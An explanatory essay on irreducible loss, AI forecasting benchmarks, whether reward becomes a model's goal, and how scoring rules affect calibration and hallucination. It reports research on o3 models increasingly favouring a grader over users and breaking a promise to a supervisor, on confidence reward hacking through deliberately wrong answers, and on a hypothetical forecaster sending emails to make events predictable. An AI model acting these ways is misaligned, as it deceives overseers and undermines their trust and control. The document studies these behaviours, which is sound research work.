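Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. When a model reads 4,095 tokens to predict the next one, there are so many possible contexts that hardly any will occur twice in a training collection, even one with trillions of tokens. Within that collection, a context that occurs only once is followed by exactly one token, so the context determines the token and the entropy is zero. Luo and colleagues accept that this may not hold for an endless source of new text.

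That exception matters a great deal because a model that trains repeatedly on a fixed collection could come close to the maximum score on that collection by memorising it. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 rolls of a die. The position in the list determines each number, so a predictor that has memorised the list can always get the maximum score on it. But even the best possible predictor will lose an average of 1.79 nats on the next roll. The argument doesn't show that a model could come close to the maximum on text it has not seen. Luo and colleagues measured their own losses on private code that was not in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain why the Farseer law fits those losses well.

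### Floors that come from the task

Some uncertainty about a text arises because there is no single right way to write it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) measures how much of the uncertainty about an output the input can resolve. It divides the rest into uncertainty that more context could remove and uncertainty that, according to Majumdar, no extra context could remove because the task is ambiguous or a matter of taste.

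Suppose there are 10 nats of uncertainty about a reply before anyone reads the request. The request removes 6, the user's files would remove another 3, and the last nat depends on taste. The ceiling is then 60%. Supplying the files would raise it to 90%, but a larger model could not raise it. Majumdar places formal proofs and arithmetic at one extreme, where the input determines the answer, and creative writing at the other. Factual questions lie in between, because someone could look up the missing facts.

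As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores, a sign that progress has stalled. Those scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, though the writing scores could also be similar because the models had similar training or because the graders are inconsistent.

The distinction is less clear for pure prediction than for writing on request. A language model in training has to predict what one particular author wrote next, which has a definite answer even in a poem. Someone who had seen the poet's drafts would predict the next line better, so even uncertainty that looks like a matter of taste may be partly removable. Conversely, many different programs can meet the same specification, so a system could pass every coding test and still have a considerable loss when predicting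 the exact program a programmer wrote.

### Forecasts of real events

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe ForecastBench, a benchmark that has put 500 new yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. Templates generate half of the questions from public data, such as whether an inflation measure will have risen by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Nobody knows the answers when the systems forecast, so the systems cannot have memorised them.

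The benchmark uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. In autumn 2025, the best language model on the leaderboard scored 0.101.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the other two companies' systems. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from markets and forecasting websites.

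The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the new systems did not answer the same questions as the superforecasters. The comparison relies on older models that shared questions with one group or the other, and it becomes less reliable over time. The statistical uncertainty is also large, and the institute considers the results better evidence that the systems have matched superforecasters than that they have overtaken them.

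Another criticism of ForecastBench is that it gives competing systems the current market price. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters' scores with the scores the prices would have earned. By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten the price after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and one of Cassi's systems came closest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or just combine market prices in a more complicated way. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, require little more than looking up data. Good Judgment has a commercial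 interest in human forecasting, but both objections are reasonable.

The forecasting website Metaculus scores people and AI systems head to head. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

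Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led a different Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, on August 20. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Judging by the two benchmarks together, the best AI systems probably now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind.

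### Parity with people and the distance to the ceiling

A tie with the best human forecasters is weak evidence about how much better a forecaster could be. Suppose that on one set of questions, the chance of a "yes" given all obtainable evidence is always either 9% or 91%. A forecaster who states the right probability each time has an expected Brier score of 0.08, the best possible. Suppose that on a second set, a thorough enough search of public records would settle every answer in advance, but superforecasters find only some of the records and also score 0.08. A system that ties with them at 0.08 on both sets has no reducible loss on the first, but all of its loss on the second is reducible.

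The Metaculus figures contain even less information about the maximum score, because they measure only the difference between two teams' scores. If both teams had answered 50% to every question, the professionals' lead would have been zero.

AI and human forecasters may also tie well below the maximum because they make the same errors. AI forecasters learn from human writing, read the same news as people and can often see the same market prices. The three language models trained from different starting points likewise shared most of their errors.

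Past progress doesn't show where the ceiling is either. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year, and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026. The projection was roughly right. But at that rate, the models would reach a perfect score of zero about five years later and then go below it, which is impossible. Improvement must slow at some point, and there is no sign yet of where.

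A clear win over superforecasters would be more informative than a tie. If a system scored 0.06 on the same questions with the same evidence, then at least 0.02 of the superforecasters' 0.081 would have been reducible. Each new record can raise this minimum, just as a better language model lowers the upper limit on the lowest achievable loss for text. But we can't know that any record is the last, partly because nobody knows what evidence will become available.

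## Does a system that falls short of its maximum reward keep trying for more?

By the best estimate, most of a strong language model's loss is irreducible, meaning that no change to the model could remove it. On average, training responds only to the part of the loss that a change in the model would reduce, so the irreducible part doesn't keep pushing the model to change. Whether the trained model tries to get a better score is a separate question, because training can lower a model's loss without giving the model the aim of lowering it.

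### The average update at the ceiling

Suppose a system has only one adjustable number, its forecast x of the probability of rain, and the true probability is 0.7. After each day, training subtracts one hundredth of the Brier score's slope from x. The slope is 2(x − y), where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. When x is 0.7, a rainy day raises the forecast by 0.006 and a dry day lowers it by 0.014. Over ten days, seven of them rainy, the rises and the falls each add up to 0.042, so the average change is zero. This is true even though the system's average Brier score is 0.21, the best it can achieve, and a perfect score is 0.

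If a run of dry days lowers the forecast to 0.6, training then raises it by an average of 0.002 a day at first. In the long run, the forecast fluctuates around 0.7, typically about 0.05 away, which makes the expected score worse by about 0.002. With steps a tenth as large, it would typically stay within about 0.015 of 0.7. This is one reason developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of training.

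The irreducible loss has no effect on the average update. It is the first term of the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (x − p)², and because it doesn't depend on x, it drops out of the slope, 2(x − p).

Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, prove a general version of this for smooth models. For any proper scoring rule, the average slope is zero at the parameters with the best expected score, even if no parameters give the true probabilities. For example, suppose the barometer splits the 70% days into 90% days and 50% days as before, but the system must give the same forecast on all of them. At 0.7, updates on the 90% days raise the forecast by an average of 0.004, and updates on the 50% days lower it by the same amount. On average, training doesn't change the forecast, although a system that could use the barometer would score better. A system whose average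 update is zero may therefore have reached only the best score its design allows, rather than the best score possible with its information.

### Constant shortfalls in reinforcement learning

A constant shortfall has no effect on the average update in reinforcement learning either. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and each earns a reward of −0.21. After each negative reward, a simple training method makes the answer the model just gave less likely. Because both answers are equally common, these changes cancel out on average.

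*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the general reason. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so training can't make every answer less likely at once. Changing every reward by the same amount leaves the average update unchanged.

Single updates are still noisy. *Cord* (2026), a paper on a type of language model that can fill in text in any order, calculates that a constant reward produces random updates whose average squared size grows with the square of the constant. Doubling the shortfall therefore quadruples that average. Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers removes this noise completely when all the rewards are equal.

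Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, makes this subtraction. If only one of eight answers to a maths problem is right, that answer counts as 7/8 above average and each wrong one as 1/8 below. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, there is no update. A problem that a model always fails therefore changes the model no more than a problem it always solves. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of the rewards, which causes distortions that the next section discusses.

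A constant shortfall can still slow learning in agents that estimate their future rewards. These agents usually discount later rewards, for example by giving each step's reward 99% of the weight of the one before. A constant −0.21 per step then lowers every estimate by 21. This doesn't change which action is best, but the agent must learn the offset of 21 accurately enough to see differences between actions that may be far smaller. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that standard methods did much worse when all rewards were shifted by a constant, but were unaffected once they subtracted the average reward.

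The constant does matter if a system can choose how many rewards to receive. If forecasting earns −0.21 on average and declining to forecast earns 0, training will favour declining, even if every forecast is as good as it could be. Subtracting a group average wouldn't help, because declining would still earn more than the average.

### Endless pressure on predictable data

Training can keep changing a model forever in the opposite case, when the data are perfectly predictable. Language models and most image classifiers give each possible answer a number called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by g, the model gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). This is 0.993 for a gap of 5 and 0.99995 for a gap of 10, but no finite gap makes it exactly 1. The log loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), is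 therefore always above zero, and widening the gap always reduces it.

Suppose training starts with a gap of zero and widens it at each step by the slope of the loss. As the gap g widens, the slope shrinks to about e⁻ᵍ, so the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The gap is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and about 13.8 after a million, while the loss falls from about 0.001 to about a millionth. Each further thousandfold increase in steps adds about 6.9 to the gap.

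If the same answer were right only 70% of the time, the best gap would be 0.85, and training would settle around it. So the average pressure disappears when chance makes the maximum score unreachable, but continues when the model can keep getting closer to the maximum.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens in all linear models trained by this method on data that some setting of the model can classify without error. The weights, the parameters that multiply the inputs, grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to one over that number. They also trained a deeper network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories:

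| Passes through the training data | Size of the weights | Training loss | Loss on new images | Error rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network made fewer mistakes on new images as training went on, but its loss on those images more than doubled because it became much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

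Computers end this process early by rounding. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 2⁻²³, or 0.00000012, to 1 gives exactly 1. In the two-answer example, e⁻ᵍ falls below this threshold after about 8.4 million steps, when the gap is about 16. The computer then rounds 1 + e⁻ᵍ to 1 and calculates a loss of exactly zero, so the system receives the maximum score even though its prediction is still not quite certain.

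Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 40% of the possible pairs. Once the networks had every training pair right, each update mostly scaled up the logits, until rounding wiped out much of the signal. At that point the networks still did no better than chance on the other pairs. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a formula that avoids the rounding, the networks learned the general rule.

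Rounding can also make training unstable. Normally, the upward push on the right answer's logit exactly balances the downward pushes on the wrong answers' logits. Rounding removes the upward push but leaves the tiny downward ones. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this imbalance can reinforce itself and make the weights grow exponentially. The model then becomes less certain about some examples, and the missing push suddenly returns for them. Because the training method had adapted to tiny pushes, it now takes a step about 50 times larger than before, and the loss jumps back to the level of random guessing. The jumps disappeared when Liu and colleagues used a more precise number format just for calculating the loss.

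These effects are strongest when a model trains on the same examples many times without any penalty on large weights. Many developers use such a penalty, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. Ordinary text also contains much that no model can predict with certainty, and for those predictions the best gaps between logits are finite even without a penalty.

### Does reward become the system's goal?

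None of this requires the system to try to do anything. The gap in the example grows because a training program keeps adding to it. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after deployment, a system with a training cut-off only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning while they act. A forecaster with frozen parameters would keep trying for a better score only if training had led it to choose outputs in order to improve that score.

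The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that training will not usually make a system want reward, and that reward is "not the optimization target". In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may find out that the button exists and what it does. But if training has only strengthened processes that deal with rubbish, the robot has no reason to want the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer clears up rubbish.

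The same argument applies to a news forecaster trained on the Brier score. The reward may strengthen habits such as checking how often similar events have happened and avoiding extreme probabilities. The forecaster could have these habits without representing the Brier score, in which case a score of 0.21 instead of 0 would give it no reason to act.

Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, a system that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim in life.

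*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a reply from the writer gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which systems the claim covers. Some systems plan by predicting the reward of each possible action and choosing the one with the highest prediction, so they aim at predicted reward by design. Turner's original argument concerned systems without such a planner, in which reward only adjusts the tendencies that produce actions.

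Language models have weakened part of Turner's argument, which assumed that a system would develop other aims before it learned what reward was. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about them can appear early, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen it. Turner now accepts this, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce systems that seek the reward signal for its own sake.

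Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives reasons why training might favour the pursuit of reward, or of something close to it. A single goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more situations than a habit useful for only one task. A system with some other long-term goal could also earn high reward by pursuing reward as a means to that goal, but this takes an extra step of reasoning, which might weaken if training never uses it. Experiments have only recently begun to test these arguments.

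### Evidence from language models

A model that pursues reward is hard to distinguish from one that tries to help its user, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The first copy will use single quotation marks more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows users.

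On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

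Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, had already found a related trend in what the models write. According to the version on OpenAI's alignment blog, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded or overseen as this kind of training went on. The behavioural test is stronger evidence, because whether a model mentions the grader is not a reliable guide to whether thoughts about the grader affect what it does. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

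These results make it hard to argue that reward only shapes habits and that models never act on their beliefs about it. They are weaker evidence against Turner's narrower claim, because using the quotation marks a grader prefers is different from trying to control the number the grader produces. The experiments also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The trend was weak or mixed on two of their four main coding tests, and none of the tests involved forecasting.

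### Do language models act to reduce their own prediction error?

According to a recent proposal, language models get a different aim from prediction itself. On this view, everything a model writes is a prediction about which world it is in. When software turns the model's words into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, the model can make its predictions come true. An action is then a belief that comes true because the model holds it, just as a person picks up a glass because they expect to. The model would need no reward function, because acting would be another way to reduce prediction error.

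The main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognises that an ethical test is artificial but sometimes behaves badly in it anyway. Under the proposal, this happens because the model continues the scene in the most fitting way. That may be right, but a model that has learned to play along with games and puzzles would do the same. The proposal also lacks a full mathematical model, so it is hard to test.

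Predicting well and acting to reduce future prediction error can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose that in a model's training text, a certain opening sentence is followed by a page of zeros one time in ten and by an ordinary story the other nine. A model that predicts well will write zeros after that sentence 10% of the time, while a model that acts to make its later predictions accurate will write them every time, because a run of zeros is very easy to predict. Training on fixed text strongly discourages always writing zeros, because a model nearly certain of them would have a very high log loss on the stories. So next-token training gives a model no direct incentive to make its surroundings predictable. If a model acquires this aim, the aim must come from later training or from how the model generalises.

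### When would a predictor become a prediction-seeking agent?

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent tries for more reward by definition, because it chooses actions to maximise its number of correct predictions. Several things would have to be true before a trained predictor behaved the same way. Suppose a company lets its news forecaster publish live forecasts and send emails, and asks it whether a manufacturer will recall a car. The forecaster now has some influence on the answer, since an email to the safety regulator could set off a recall.

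A forecaster that influences events is seeking correct predictions only if it meets three conditions. First, it must foresee what its email to the regulator will do and send it for that reason. It might instead email only to ask for information and cause a recall by accident. Second, the outcome it prefers must be accuracy. A forecaster that cared about its customers' profits might send a very different email, or none. Third, it must care about accuracy over a long enough period for the email to have its effect. A forecaster that only tries to answer the current question as well as possible, given the world as it is, has no reason to send an email that changes next month's news.

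Training could produce such an agent directly if the company scores the live forecasts and trains the system on the results. Emails that make recalls easier to predict would then tend to earn more reward, and training would strengthen whatever led the system to send them. At first the system might send them out of habit, but if it can plan, it might come to send them deliberately. Consequence-invariant training, which a later section examines, is meant to remove this incentive.

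The aim could also arise from training on questions that were already settled. A model might learn from them that the grader rewards accurate forecasts, and then keep pursuing accuracy in a setting where it can influence events. It could do so even if its parameters were frozen and it received no further reward. The results from o3 make this more plausible for forecasters trained by reinforcement learning than for models trained only to predict text, but they are not evidence that any forecaster has done it.

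Unlike the rain forecaster, an agent that met all these conditions could reduce the shortfall by changing the probability of the outcome it predicts. The term p(1 − p) dropped out of the forecaster's updates because nothing she says affects the weather. If the chance of a recall is 50%, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If sending an email would raise that chance to 95%, the best possible expected score would improve to about 0.05, so the agent would have a reason to send it.

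## What does a system learn when it is graded on things it cannot know?

Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". A model trained on this quiz will learn to answer every question, and the scoring gives it no incentive to show which answers are guesses.

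Proper scoring rules avoid this problem for a forecaster that only states probabilities. A model trained with them can still learn bad habits if it also chooses the answer that its probability refers to, if the training method rescales the scores, or if the model picks its own questions.

### Guessing and hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading is a main reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

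Errors about facts a model could not have learned begin in pretraining, when it is trained to predict text. Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and text on the subject always names a date. The best possible forecast, the one with the lowest expected log loss, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1 in 365. But when the model writes, it draws one of those dates and presents it like any other fact, so it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

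Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any model that writes statements can also sort them into true and false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If the sorting is tested on half true statements and half random errors, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small for birthdays if the model is well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

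A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text very badly. Later training could teach it to withhold its guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Suppose two models each know 60 of the 100 answers on a test. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40 questions, while Model B guesses and gets 30% of them right. Model B scores 72 to Model A's 60, despite giving 28 false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers for later training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

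As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers on the main benchmarks. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make guessing worthwhile only above 50%, 75% or 90% confidence, the penalty must be 1, 3 or 9 points respectively. (The paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 breaks even at 67%.) With a penalty of 3, Model B would lose a net 72 points on its 40 guesses and finish with −12, compared with Model A's 60.

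Some evidence suggests that a similar change works in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea is not new. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading. Their more distinctive claim is that adding tests for hallucination will achieve little while the well-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

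A more serious objection is that a penalty works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the correct answer, 1, is knowable. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong count will give it even if the penalty is 9 points. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that later training destroys the calibration that models have after pretraining, which would make this problem worse.

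It is also unclear how much hallucination the benchmarks cause. The argument shows that a model aiming for a high test score should guess, but not that real models guess for this reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported that GPT-5 still hallucinated, but significantly less. Most benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" at the time, so developers can evidently make progress without changing the benchmarks first.

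### Rewards for stated confidence

A penalty for wrong answers reveals only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold, so an answer given with 76% confidence looks the same as one given with 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence along with each answer. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets a point for being right, minus the Brier score of its confidence.

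If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

Without the point for being right, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. For example, it could answer "banana" when asked for the capital of France. This strategy would earn the maximum score on any question, however uncertain the true answer, but the answers would be useless.

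The table compares five possible rewards. The first three columns of numbers assume that the model states its confidence honestly.

| Reward | Answer with a 5% chance | Answer with a 30% chance | Answer with a 70% chance | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point for being right | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier score | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Point minus the Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
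| Point minus log loss | −0.15 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Two points minus the Brier score | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 0 |

With log loss, even when a model gets a point for being right, an honest answer earns more on average than a deliberately wrong one only if it has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues point out that because log loss has no upper limit, it can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly.

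*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking and finds it in several language models. These models generally abstained more often as their accuracy fell. The experiments counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so abstaining was an easy way to be wrong on purpose. A model that says "I don't know" more often has therefore not necessarily become more honest.

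One solution is to give log loss less weight. If the reward is a point for being right minus 0.19 times the log loss (the exact factor is 1/ln 202), a more likely answer earns more as long as its chance of being right is above 1 in 203. The lowest confidence the models could state was 1 in 202, and models trained with this reward did not show the hacking.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured expected calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

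A model trained only to answer correctly got 63.0% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier score to the reward cut the calibration error to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1%. A model that claimed certainty on every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have a calibration error of 0.37, so the first model had apparently learned to claim near-certainty about everything. The comparison puts the first model at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had to state its confidence only at test time.

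The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training for correctness alone. After training with the combined reward, it was 0.21, which is still large.

### Three rewards for open-ended forecasts

The same choice arises when a model forecasts events without a list of possible answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. A typical question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gave one name and the probability that the name was right.

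Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. The first gave one point for being right. The second, which they call the Brier score, is the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used, so it already includes one point for being right. The third added another point for being right, as in the last row of the table.

When the model was rewarded only for being right, it was so poorly calibrated that its average Brier-type score was negative, worse than if it had given every answer a confidence of 0%. The second reward produced good calibration, but the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of the questions. The third reward reduced this to about 4% and raised accuracy, while the Brier-type score stayed just as good.

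The expected rewards explain the difference. Under the second reward, an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" earns 0. Guessing is slightly better, but noisy training can easily miss such a small advantage. The extra point for a correct answer raises the average to 0.0525, or 21 times as much. This point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. A proper score determines which answer is best, but a model still may not learn to give it if the second-best answer earns almost as much.

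Guessing does less harm here than in the birthday example, because the model labels a 5% guess as 5%. Users can filter out such guesses, and Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing answers below 10% confidence with "I do not know". Training on forecasts also improved the model's calibration on three general benchmarks of facts and reasoning.

### Drift towards certainty

A forecaster answering a yes-or-no question can't substitute a deliberately wrong answer, and a strictly proper score gives it a reason to state exactly what it believes. Even so, training on outcomes can push its forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the training data, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*.

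One likely reason is that each question has only one outcome. Suppose that in December, SpaceX has a 70% chance of completing an orbital flight by June, and in March it succeeds. If the model trains on this question once, the outcome is one sample among thousands, and other events that had a 70% chance but didn't happen balance it. If it trains on the question fifty times, it can get a perfect score by memorising the answer "100%", which doesn't help it predict the next launch.

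Lee and colleagues suggest stopping training early or using prediction-market prices as targets alongside the outcomes. A single outcome is a poor estimate of a 70% chance, with an average squared error of 0.21, while a market price that is 10 percentage points off has a squared error of 0.01. But the average of many outcomes gets closer to the true probability as outcomes accumulate. If the market is off by 10 points in the same direction on every similar question, about 21 outcomes are enough to match its accuracy. Market prices are therefore most useful for rare events such as presidential elections. A model trained only on market prices would have difficulty beating the market.

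Developers can also cause drift by capping log loss to avoid infinite penalties. Ye and colleagues point out that if the score treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, it is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a 0.05% chance. A forecaster who says 0% gets the same loss as one who honestly says 0.05% if the event happens, and a slightly lower loss if it doesn't.

Outcome-based training often improves calibration. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions with a log-loss reward and no early stopping. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that language-model forecasters often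 still have calibration problems.

In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models forecast the next day's events each evening and learned from the results a day later. Over eight days of training on the Brier score, their accuracy and calibration generally improved. But the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve an answer by the scheduled time.

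Discarding unresolved questions could bias a forecaster even if its score is proper. Suppose 30% of the events happen and news sites report all of them promptly, but half of the events that don't happen still have no confirmed result the next evening. The system would discard 35% of its questions, and events that happened would make up 46% of the rest. A forecaster perfectly calibrated on those remaining questions would forecast 46% when the true chance was 30%.

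### Dividing rewards by their spread

The training method can also cause overconfidence. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the earlier example, the chance of rain is 70% and the two forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9. Each reward differs from the average of the two by 0.04 if it rains and by 0.16 if it stays dry. Without the division, training favours the honest 0.7, because 0.9 loses four times as much on a dry day as it gains on a rainy one.

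The standard deviation of the scores is 0.04 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry. After the division, both forecasts' scores are 1 away from the average in either case. The forecast of 0.9 then gains 0.7 from rainy days and loses only 0.3 from dry ones, so training favours it. The division removes the information that the gap between the two forecasts' scores was much larger on dry days, when 0.9 was the worse forecast, than on rainy days, when 0.7 was.

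Ye and colleagues prove a result for any number of outcomes. If outcome k has probability q(k), and the rewards have standard deviation σ(k) when it happens, GRPO trains the model toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σ(k). (GRPO adds a tiny constant to σ(k) to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is about 1.9, so the model learns to report 90% instead of 70%. The learned probabilities are correct only if the rewards have the same standard deviation for every outcome. The proof assumes large groups of answers based on the same evidence, and it describes the direction of a single update rather than the result of a whole training run.

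With the Brier score, the taught probability also changes as the model learns. If the forecasts in a group differ only slightly, the formula implies that the taught odds equal the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. When the true chance is 70%, training moves a forecast of 50% to the correct 70%. But training then pushes the forecast from 70% towards 84%, from 84% towards 92%, and so on towards certainty.

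The distortion can also make a forecast too cautious. If the two forecasts in the rain example were 0.1 and 0.3, training would push the model towards 37%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can shift probability from one outcome to another. If rewards are less spread out for more likely outcomes, the taught forecast is always at least as extreme as the honest one.

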